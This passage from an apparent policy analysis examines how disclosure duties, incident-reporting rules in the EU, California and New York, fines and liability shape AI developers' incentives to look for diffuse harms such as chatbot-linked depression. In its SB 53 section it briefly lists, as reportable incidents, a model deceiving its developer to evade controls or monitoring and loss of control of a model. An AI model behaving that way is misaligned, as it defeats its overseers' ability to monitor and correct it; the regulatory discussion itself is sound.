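*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this danger with a model of firms that don't know how risky their products are. Each firm can pay a cost *k*, which differs between firms, to learn *h*, the average harm its product does to a buyer. Consumers can't observe *h* or tell whether the firm knows it, and they buy less when they expect more harm. In the basic model, nobody compensates the victims.

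Let π(*x*) be the firm's profit when consumers expect a harm of *x*, and let E stand for the average over all possible values of *h*. If the law requires disclosure, a firm that investigates must reveal *h*, so it earns π(*h*). A firm that does not investigate has nothing to reveal, and consumers assume the average harm. The value of investigating is:

mandatory disclosure: E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

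This is positive because a firm that knows its risk can set a more profitable price.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals only good news. Let *z* be the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm. A firm that finds *h* below *z* announces it. A firm that finds anything worse keeps quiet and earns π(*z*), the same as if it had never investigated. The value of investigating is then:

voluntary disclosure: E[π(*h*) − π(*z*), or 0 if *h* is above *z*]

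Investigating is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure for two reasons. A firm that gets bad news can hide it, which raises the payoff from investigating. Consumers also know that some silent firms are hiding something, so they expect more harm than average from every silent firm, which lowers the payoff from staying ignorant. Since a firm investigates only if doing so is worth more than *k*, fewer firms will investigate when the law requires them to disclose the results.

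Society may still be better off with mandatory disclosure, because consumers learn about the dangers that firms do find. Polinsky and Shavell give numerical examples of both outcomes. In these examples, the harm is either 4 or 6, and 90% of consumers value the product at 5 while the rest value it at 7. Investigating costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1.

| | 80% chance that the harm is 4 | 25% chance that the harm is 4 |
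|---|---|---|
| Value of investigating, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of investigating, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that investigate, mandatory disclosure | Half | None |
| Firms that investigate, voluntary disclosure | Half | Half |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms investigate under both rules, so mandatory disclosure gives consumers better information. In the second, mandatory disclosure lowers the value of investigating to just below 0.2, so no firm investigates. Voluntary disclosure does slightly better there because some firms discover that their products are safer than people assumed, and more people then buy them.

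The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability if every victim receives full compensation. Consumers then have no reason to care how risky a product is, so disclosure doesn't affect sales. The difference remains under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing and consumers still bear the harm.

This way out is not available when harms are untraceable. Each depressed chatbot user in the earlier example has an attributable share of 9.1%, so a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities will compensate none of them, even under strict liability. Users bear the harm themselves and would want to know about it. The developer is then in the same position as a firm in the version of the model without liability, and a duty to disclose makes looking for harms less valuable to it.

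The model leaves out two things that affect how much an AI developer gains from investigating. Its firms use what they learn only to set prices and make announcements, whereas a developer can also repair its AI model, which increases the gain. But disclosing a harm may help plaintiffs sue, which reduces it. The model also assumes that the government can, at least sometimes, find out whether a firm has information that it should have disclosed.

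### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it does not require them to search for it. What gets reported therefore depends heavily on whether services choose to look.

Companies that search for abuse material report far more of it. In 2023 Meta's services filed about 30.6 million reports, Google filed about 1.47 million, and Apple filed 267. Meta and Google routinely compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Apple announced a similar plan in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service, but abandoned it in 2022 after privacy campaigners objected. These counts do not measure how much abuse material each company's customers have, because people share images more widely on a social network than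 in private storage, and one image that spreads quickly can produce thousands of reports. But Google, which also stores private files, filed about 5,500 times as many reports as Apple, and a difference in their customers is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new option to combine related reports, and the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Meta had also begun encrypting private Messenger conversations by default, which prevents it from scanning them. A regulator that looked only at the total might have concluded that abuse was declining.

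A high count is not always useful either. The centre received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data it gathered to train models. Amazon gave no details of where the material came from, so investigators could do little with its reports. A reporting duty therefore has to specify what a report must contain.

Most large companies do search, but matching known images is cheap, and the public mostly blames the people who uploaded them. A study of whether a chatbot causes depression is expensive and might show that the developer itself was at fault, so the same voluntary approach is less likely to work.

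Congress also has a constitutional reason not to require searches for abuse material. If the government ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude evidence found without a warrant. This objection is weaker for a requirement to study illness rates, because the purpose is not to prosecute users.

### Triggers that require causation or only association

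A causation trigger makes an event reportable only if there is reason to think the product caused it. An association trigger makes an event reportable if it happened during or soon after use of the product, whatever the cause. A rate trigger, which is less common, makes a rise in an event's frequency reportable.

Applied to the chatbot with 10 million users and 11,000 serious depressive episodes a year, they give very different results:

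| Trigger | Reports the developer would owe |
|---|---|
| Causation: the chatbot probably caused this episode | None, because the probability is 9.1% in each case |
| Association: the person had recently used the chatbot | Up to 11,000, of which 10,000 describe background cases |
| Rate: episodes are more common among users than among similar non-users | One, if the developer has compared the rates |

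The causation trigger fails even if the developer is honest. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer must judge whether the chatbot caused the harm, and a finding that it did could be used in court.

The association trigger covers every case that the chatbot caused, but the authority can't tell from the reports which cases those are. The reports are useful only if the authority also knows the number of users and the background rate, and if it receives nearly all cases. If it received 6% of them, as in the median study of drug reactions, it would have 660 reports. It would also have 660 if the chatbot were harmless and users reported 6.6% of their 10,000 episodes, so a small change in people's willingness to report would hide the entire effect.

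An association trigger also needs a time limit. Thirty seconds may be enough for a car crash, but depression can develop over months. Because more than half of US adults use generative AI for personal purposes, a limit of several months would make a large share of US depression cases reportable, often by more than one company.

The European Union already uses a rate trigger for medical devices. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents or expected side effects, compared with what they predicted in their technical documentation. A rate trigger is the only one of the three triggers that fits an untraceable harm. But a company that doesn't calculate the rate won't find an increase to report, so the rule must also require the calculation.

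### The US order on crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, has used an association trigger for automated vehicles since June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers cars that drive themselves and cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a human's supervision. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so crashes still count when the system switches off, or the driver switches it off, just before impact. The company does not have to think that the system contributed, and many of the reports describe another driver hitting a stationary robotaxi.

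In 2025, NHTSA amended the order for the third time. Under the version that took effect that June, companies have five days, instead of one, to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must also report a crash within five days if a self-driving car needs towing, but a tow alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. Companies report other crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

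A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back more data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. The first figures on driver-assistance systems, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla, whose cars transmit a lot of data, accounted for 273 of them and Honda for 90. Nobody could tell from these figures whose system was safer, partly because they did not include the distance people had driven with each system switched on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

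If regulators or customers treated a high count of reported incidents as proof of danger, manufacturers would have a reason to collect less telemetry. A rule can avoid this by setting a minimum level of data collection for all manufacturers and requiring them to report how much people use each system.

For AI, an association trigger works best where the harm is easy to notice and closely follows use. For example, a developer could be required to report any unauthorised payment made during an AI agent's session, or any suicide it learns of that came soon after a conversation about suicide. An authority could then investigate those cases without waiting for proof of causation. The trigger would not reveal the extra cases of depression.

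### What the AI rules make reportable

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The table shows how the main rules in the European Union, California and New York would treat the 1,000 cases of depression that the chatbot causes.

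| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 | Are the 1,000 cases reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some large-scale incidents | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk |
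| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | In force | Not individually; arguably as a group after a study |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | In force | No |
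| California, SB 243 | Number of times a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | In force; first reports due July 2027 | No, because it counts referrals |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

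The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to report such an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

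The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets serious harm to health to include a psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning, so a serious depressive episode would qualify. The causal link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. But the harm must be one that would probably not have occurred without the incident, so no individual user's harm qualifies when the attributable share is 9.1%.

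The cases might pass the test as a group. If a good study showed that the chatbot had raised the rate of illness by 10%, the chatbot would very likely have made some users ill. But the test in the draft is whether the harm would have occurred "in its concrete form", which suggests an identifiable injury. The draft also defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, whereas a chatbot that harms people through agreeable replies may be working as designed. A developer's lawyers could therefore argue that the study's findings did not have to be reported.

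A stricter deadline of two days applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The draft lists public health among those interests, but an event counts only if it breaks EU law and first qualifies as a serious incident, so the same obstacle remains for diffuse harms.

The draft covers discrimination better. Breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Because the reportable event is a pattern across many decisions, the supplier of an unfair hiring model might have to report it even if no rejected applicant could prove discrimination. But the time limit for reporting starts only when somebody notices the pattern.

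After a serious incident, the supplier must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for AI because an overnight update could otherwise remove the version that did the harm.

The Act also gives suppliers a limited duty to look for problems. The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires them to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. The data must let them check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A supplier could meet this duty without comparing illness among users and non-users. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template,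 by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that template to ask suppliers of relevant systems to measure specific injuries.

The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But the amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so until then the two articles apply to few if any systems. The amendments also change who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to a national authority.

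For an ordinary chatbot, the more relevant provision is Article 55, which covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

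The scope of the Act's reporting duties remains uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission can also question developers itself. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

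### California and New York

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on governing the most advanced models. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events so that the state could monitor the effects of AI after release. It argued that existing regulators could often deal with the harms reported, and that the reports would also show where new powers were needed.

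SB 53, which California passed later that year, is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

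The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specified dangers, such as help with making weapons or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The 1,000 cases of depression are 20 times the casualty threshold, but they arise from millions of separate conversations and involve none of those dangers.

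The rule on deception is still a useful precedent because it makes a warning sign reportable before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers could do the same for warning signs of diffuse harm, for instance by requiring a developer to report a sharp rise in the share of sampled conversations in which its model encourages delusions. Such a rule would also need to require the sampling.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version would not have covered the depression cases either, because the harm had to come from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

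SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, comes closer to the example because it deals with mental health. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year on their procedures for detecting and responding to such thoughts, and on how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must report this whether or not the chatbot caused any harm, but the number of referrals doesn't measure illness. A rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the chatbot has more users, or that the operator has improved its detector. An operator with a poor detector would report a low number even if many users were in danger.

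### What a duty to look would add

None of these rules requires a developer to find out whether its chatbot raises the rate of depression, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't. Abraham and colleagues make a similar point about types of harm with no recorded incidents, calling the lack of records "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence".

A duty to look for harms would require periodic studies of whole populations of users. A regulator would name the harms to study, such as new cases of depression or psychosis and suicide attempts. Researchers would compare how often these harms occurred among users and similar non-users, and file the results by a fixed date regardless of what they found. The duty would begin when a product reached a certain number of users, even if no one had complained. It would go further than the FDA's power to order studies of approved drugs,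 which depends on a known or suspected risk.

This would remove the choice that Polinsky and Shavell's result depends on. In their model, mandatory disclosure reduces investigation because firms can respond by staying ignorant. They acknowledge that a government that could perfectly control how much firms investigate should also make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and they give two examples of how narrow existing rules are. The US requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to flames but not the toxicity of the smoke.

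A list of named harms would have similar gaps. The regulator could revise it each year using complaints, doctors' suspicions and searches of sampled conversations. But the list would still omit harms nobody had thought of, so the studies would have to supplement other monitoring.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks they create each year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and must pay for independent audits. But each company chooses much of the method and can describe a risk without measuring how many people fell ill. A chatbot with 10 million users would fall below the threshold.

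### Making the studies informative

A developer that had to conduct a study but did not want to find anything could make the study too small. With a background rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula used earlier shows how large a rise different studies would reliably detect:

| People in each group | Smallest rise that the study would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 170% |
| 100,000 | 44% |
| 1 million | 13% |
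| 1.6 million | 10% |

A study of 10,000 users could easily find "no significant effect" even if the chatbot had doubled the rate of depression. The rule should therefore specify the smallest rise a study must be able to detect, and every report should state that figure next to its result. Researchers should also file their methods before they see the data, so they can't pick the comparison that makes the chatbot look safest.

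Requiring developers to report all results, including reassuring ones, makes the worrying ones easier to interpret. Suppose ten developers each study ten harms, and none of their products causes any harm. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, each study has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding an increase, so two or three of the 100 studies will probably raise a false alarm. A regulator that saw all 100 results would know that a first alarm might be false. It could order a second study with new data, and save stronger measures for findings that recur. Repetition also helps catch real harms. A study with 80% power misses one real effect in five, but two independent studies would both miss it only 4% of the time.

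A larger sample cannot correct for users who were already more prone to illness. Researchers can check for this by also comparing rates of a condition that chatbots almost certainly don't affect, such as appendicitis. If users appeared to have 10% more appendicitis as well, the two groups probably differed in some way the researchers had not accounted for. A normal rate would be reassuring but would not rule out every difference, since people may turn to a chatbot because they feel low.

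### Who should carry out and pay for the studies

The developer knows who uses its model and can best afford a study, but it has an interest in the result. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by charging developers a fee and choosing the researchers itself. The researchers could use coded usage and health records, linked as described earlier.

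Some of this needs legal powers that governments already use elsewhere. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to provide data. They suggest governments start with simple facts, such as how many people use a model, where they are, and whether they use it for purposes like therapy. These would help a regulator decide which products to study first. Voluntary agreements would be quicker to arrange, but the companies that choose to share data may not be typical.

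Not every product justifies a study. Suppose each case of depression costs $100,000, so the 1,000 extra cases cost $100 million a year, and a repair would cost $30 million. If there is a 20% chance that the harm exists, a study that would reveal it is worth up to $14 million to society, which is 20% of the $70 million net saving from the repair. With a tenth as many users, the harm would be $10 million a year, less than the cost of the repair, although a repair that lasted several years or a cheap warning might still be worthwhile. This is a reason to exempt small products, but an exemption based on each company's size would miss a harmful model that hundreds of small deployers had built into their services.

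The regulator could address this by counting users of the underlying model across all deployers and studying them together. A deployer with 100,000 users could by itself reliably detect only a rise of 44% or more, but 16 such deployers would together have enough users to detect a 10% rise. A joint study of several competing chatbots would save money, because it would need only one group of non-users. It would also help researchers account for people who use more than one chatbot, because the records would show which ones each person had used and how much.

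## Setting penalties, protections and liability so that looking pays

Fines and damages discourage monitoring when a developer that has investigated is easier to catch than one that hasn't. In the companion chatbot example, regulators catch a developer that has investigated half the time and one that hasn't only a tenth of the time, but the fine when caught is twice the harm for both. The most direct fix is to make the fine depend on whether the developer investigated.

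### A higher fine for not looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico set two fines for each harm, so that a firm's expected fine equals the harm, *h*, whether or not it has investigated:

fine if it investigated = *h* ÷ *p*

fine if it did not = *h* ÷ *q*

If *p* (the chance of being caught after investigating) is 0.5 and *q* (the chance without investigating) is 0.1, the fine is twice the harm for a developer that investigated and ten times the harm for one that didn't. A developer that doesn't look now has a 20% chance of an expected fine of $100 million and a 20% chance of an expected fine of $50 million, for a total expected fine of $30 million. Looking still costs $21 million, so the developer gains $9 million by looking, exactly as much as society does.

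Under the two fines, a developer that finds the $50 million harm expects to pay $50 million, so it rightly keeps the popular feature instead of making an $80 million repair. A single fine of ten times the harm would push it to make the repair.

The higher fine grows quickly as the harm becomes harder to trace:

| Chance of catching a developer that did not look | Fine needed for a $100 million harm |
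|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 0 | No fine is enough |

Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that nothing limits the size of a fine. In practice, statutes often cap fines, courts resist penalties far out of proportion to the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose *q* is 1% and the developer could pay at most $5 billion. Not looking would then cost it an expected $20 million, slightly less than looking, so it wouldn't look. Fines after the fact therefore fail as harms become untraceable, and a lawmaker who wants developers to find such harms has to require them to look.

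### Signs that a developer has looked

Regulators usually can't observe how thoroughly a firm has investigated, and if investigating reduces a firm's penalty, the firm has a strong incentive to claim that it did. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes that a regulator can observe.

The first is how the regulator discovered the harm. Investigations leave documents behind, so a revealing internal document is itself a sign that the firm looked. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of the firms that investigated and 15% of those that didn't. It finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated and 20% of the cases against the others. The fine is one and one-third times the harm if the regulator found such a document, and eight times the harm if it didn't:

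investigated: (0.21 × 1⅓) + (0.09 × 8) = 1

did not investigate: (0.03 × 1⅓) + (0.12 × 8) = 1

Both firms therefore expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected payments equal the harm only if that fine is one and one-third times the harm.) Under such a rule, an AI developer would pay less if its own study revealed the harm than if outside researchers found it in hospital records. Punitive damages tend to make the developer pay more when its own study revealed the harm.

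A regulator can also reward disclosure. In the chatbot example, a developer that reported a harm would pay a fine equal to the harm, while one that kept quiet would pay ten times the harm if caught. A developer that found the $50 million harm and hid it would expect to pay $250 million, so it would rather report it and pay $50 million. But firms choose what to report, and Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might admit to a small problem to distract the regulator from a large one. The regulator also has to keep checking firms that report nothing, because some of them never looked for harms.

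The third sign is the absence of a repair. Under "inverse negligence", a firm pays an extra fine for any harm it would have repaired if it had known about it. A developer that looked would have spent $30 million to remove the $100 million harm, so a developer that left it in place probably didn't look. Adding $1.2 billion to the usual $200 million fine for that harm would raise the cost of not looking to $30 million. The extra fine does not apply to the $50 million harm, which even a well-informed developer would leave in place. The regulator must know roughly what repairs cost to use this rule.

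All these schemes also require estimates of *p* and *q*. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking firms for statistical evidence, since firms are the ones complaining that investigating makes them easier to catch. But *q* depends on how many harms escape detection, and nobody has a count of those for AI. The limit in the table still applies, because each scheme relies on sometimes catching a developer that stayed ignorant.

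### What happened when regulators rewarded self-audits

Colorado's attempt to fine Coors over emissions that the brewer had discovered itself was one of several well-publicised cases in the 1990s that led companies to demand protection. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. Environmental fines there have a "gravity" component, which reflects how serious the violation is, and an "economic benefit" component, which takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rules. The EPA offered to waive the whole gravity component if a firm:

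- found the violation through a systematic audit programme;
- reported it within 10 days, later extended to 21;
- corrected it within 60 days;
- took steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperated with the agency.

A firm that found the violation in some other way could still have 75% of the gravity component waived. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm did not qualify.

A similar policy would do little for the chatbot developer in the example, because the discount goes only to firms that make repairs, and the developer fears finding the $50 million harm, which is not worth repairing. The policy could help with damage done before a repair, unless the regulator classed an illness affecting hundreds of people as serious harm.

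The EPA presented the number of disclosures as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, checked what the firms had reported:

| Type of violation | Found through the Audit Policy | Found through ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
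| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 violations came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Paperwork violations can be serious, but the EPA also proposed lower fines, before any discount, for self-reported cases. Firms may not have disclosed worse violations, or the policy's conditions may have excluded them. Either way, a count of disclosures is weak evidence of whether companies are looking for the harms that matter most.

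Leniency also seems to work best when firms already fear detection. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, review earlier studies in which firms were more likely to report themselves after an inspection, a prosecution or a warning that the regulator was targeting them. Their own study of the Audit Policy found that firms that reported violations later had better compliance records, and that regulators then inspected them less. Firms that were already improving may have been more willing to report, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement. A developer whose model causes untraceable harm has no comparable reason to fear that inspectors will find it first.

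Many US states went further than the EPA. Some created a privilege that keeps a company's audit report out of legal proceedings. Others granted companies complete immunity from penalties for violations they reported and corrected, or limited immunity modelled on the EPA's discount. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic air emissions under these laws from 1989 to 2003, using data on 93 industries across the 50 states.

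| State law | Toxic emissions | Government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Fell about 16% | Fell 5–15% |
| Limited immunity | Fell, but not significantly in every model | Fell 5–10% |
| Complete immunity | Rose about 12% | Rose 7–17% |

The table's emissions estimates come from a model that ignores the previous year's emissions. When the model includes them, the estimated effects are smaller: privilege lowers emissions by about 8% a year, and complete immunity raises them by 4.5% a year. Guerrero and Innes conclude that all the protections encourage audits, but that complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent pollution.

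This is the best evidence here that protecting audits can reduce harm and that too much protection can increase it, but it is indirect. Guerrero and Innes observed emissions and inspections, not audits, and the companies reported the emissions themselves. States with different laws may also have differed in other ways that changed over time, which the comparison could not fully control for.

A privilege for AI developers would have to come with higher fines. Suppose it made a developer that had investigated as hard to catch as one that hadn't, reducing the chance of being caught, *p*, to 10%. If the fine stayed at twice the harm, a developer that found the $100 million harm would expect to pay only $20 million, so it would not spend $30 million on the repair. Raising the fine to ten times the harm would restore the right incentives to investigate and repair.

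Privilege also disadvantages victims, whose only evidence may be the developer's own study. A narrower privilege could keep the study out of private lawsuits but require the developer to give it to a regulator, which could then order a repair.

### Making the developer pay its share

Proportional liability addresses a problem that fines and privileges do not, which is that no single victim can prove causation. In the example of the 10 million users, the chatbot caused 1,000 of 11,000 cases of serious depression. If each case costs $100,000, each of the 11,000 users with depression would receive 9.1% of that, or about $9,090. The developer would pay $100 million in total, which equals the cost of the 1,000 cases the chatbot caused.

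The developer would pay the right amount, but about $91 million of it would go to the 10,000 users who would have become ill anyway, and the 1,000 whom the chatbot harmed would each recover only an eleventh of their loss. The rule also depends on ill users making claims. If only 1,000 of the 11,000 did, the developer would pay about $9 million.

Errors in the study would change how much the developer owes. If the estimated relative risk were 1.05 instead of 1.1, the developer would owe about $52 million, and at 1.15 it would owe about $143 million. If the chatbot were harmless and its users were already 10% more prone to depression than other people, the developer would still owe $100 million.

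Handling small claims individually would also be wasteful. At $20,000 per claim for lawyers, experts and court time, distributing $100 million would cost $220 million. A regulator could avoid most of that cost by collecting a single payment based on the study and spending it on treatment, although the payment would then work more like a tax than compensation.

Market-share liability solves a different problem, not knowing whose product was involved. American courts developed it for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed a rare cancer years later and could not show which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, with each liable in proportion to its market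 share. Ramakrishnan calls this the best-known case of courts relaxing the requirement to prove causation, though he considers their changes for asbestos victims far more important in practice.

Suppose 1,000 people are poisoned by a recipe that must have come from a chatbot, but nobody can tell which one. Under market-share liability, a developer with 20% of the market would pay for 200 of them. This makes sense if the products are equally dangerous, like identical pills. But some chatbots are more dangerous than others, and a developer that made its own safe would gain little. If it had caused 200 of the cases and prevented them all, the total would fall to 800 and its share to 160, so it would save the cost of only 40 cases. Logs that identify the model are a better solution where they exist. Market-share liability alone also doesn't address depression with many possible causes, although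 a court could combine it with proportional liability.

### Liability for failing to test

Proportional liability needs someone to measure the attributable share, so a developer may still prefer not to find out. In 1997, the legal scholar Margaret Berger proposed making ignorance itself the basis for liability. *Outrageous Fortune and the Criminalization of Mass Torts* (Nagareda, 1998) describes her proposal as addressing companies that test a product too little, withhold information when problems appear, and do no further research after bad news. She would let people sue such a company without proving general causation.

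The effect on the incentive to look depends on what happens to a developer that does test. The table assumes that every ill user sues and, under Berger's rule, recovers in full if the developer did not test:

| Rule | Developer pays after a sound study | Developer pays if nobody studies the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | $100 million | $0 |
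| Berger's rule, with ordinary proof for developers that test | $0 | $1.1 billion |
| Berger's rule, with proportional liability for developers that test | $100 million | $1.1 billion |

Berger's rule gives the developer a strong reason to test. But if the ordinary rule applies afterwards, the developer has no legal reason to repair what it finds, because no individual victim can win in court. Combining Berger's rule with proportional liability gives the developer a reason both to test and to repair.

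A payment of $1.1 billion is eleven times the harm, but if such a lawsuit had only a 10% chance of succeeding, the expected payment would be close to the right amount. The greater danger is that the rule could penalize developers of harmless products. If the chatbot caused no depression, its users would still have 10,000 cases a year, and a developer that had not tested could owe $1 billion for them. Developers would therefore pay for tests even when the chance of finding anything was too small to justify the cost.

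Nagareda objects to this separation of blame from harm. His main example is Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer of silicone breast implants, which put off safety tests for more than a decade. It entered bankruptcy proceedings after many lawsuits, even though research had largely failed to support a link between implants and connective-tissue disease. He thinks elected bodies, not juries in damages claims, should decide whether to punish a company for misconduct that hurt nobody.

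A milder version would make the company pay for the missing research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should force companies to investigate as well as disclose. It builds on Alexandra Lahav's proposed "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order the chatbot developer to fund a $5 million study instead of paying $1.1 billion. This avoids most of the overpayment and produces the evidence that victims lack, but it gives a developer little reason to do the study in advance. If there were a 10% chance of such an order, waiting would cost an expected $500,000, compared with $5 million for studying the product straight away.

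### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes proof easier but does not directly penalise a failure to test. It makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws implementing it. The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

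Only about a third of EU countries had published draft laws as the deadline approached, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the new rules. However, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

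The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A serious depressive episode could therefore qualify. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people, not for money the agent loses. The directive does not cover discrimination alone either, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model would need to rely on other laws.

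Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* identifies two procedural changes that matter for proof, access to evidence and presumptions that a company can rebut. They work as follows:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
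- If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

These rules should help a family that has alarming transcripts but doesn't understand how the model works. They help much less when the attributable share is 9.1%, because a causal link is unlikely in any one case. Even if a court presumed causation, the developer could rebut the presumption with its own study, which shows that about 91% of cases would have happened anyway.

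That possibility gives a developer some reason to carry out a study. But the disclosure rule discourages studies, because it covers only logs and studies that the developer already has. It therefore increases *p* more than *q* unless other laws require the developer to keep records. The directive would improve the incentive more if courts also presumed causation against developers that had failed to investigate.

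A separate EU law on AI liability remains uncertain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to revive it.

### Extra damages for failing to investigate

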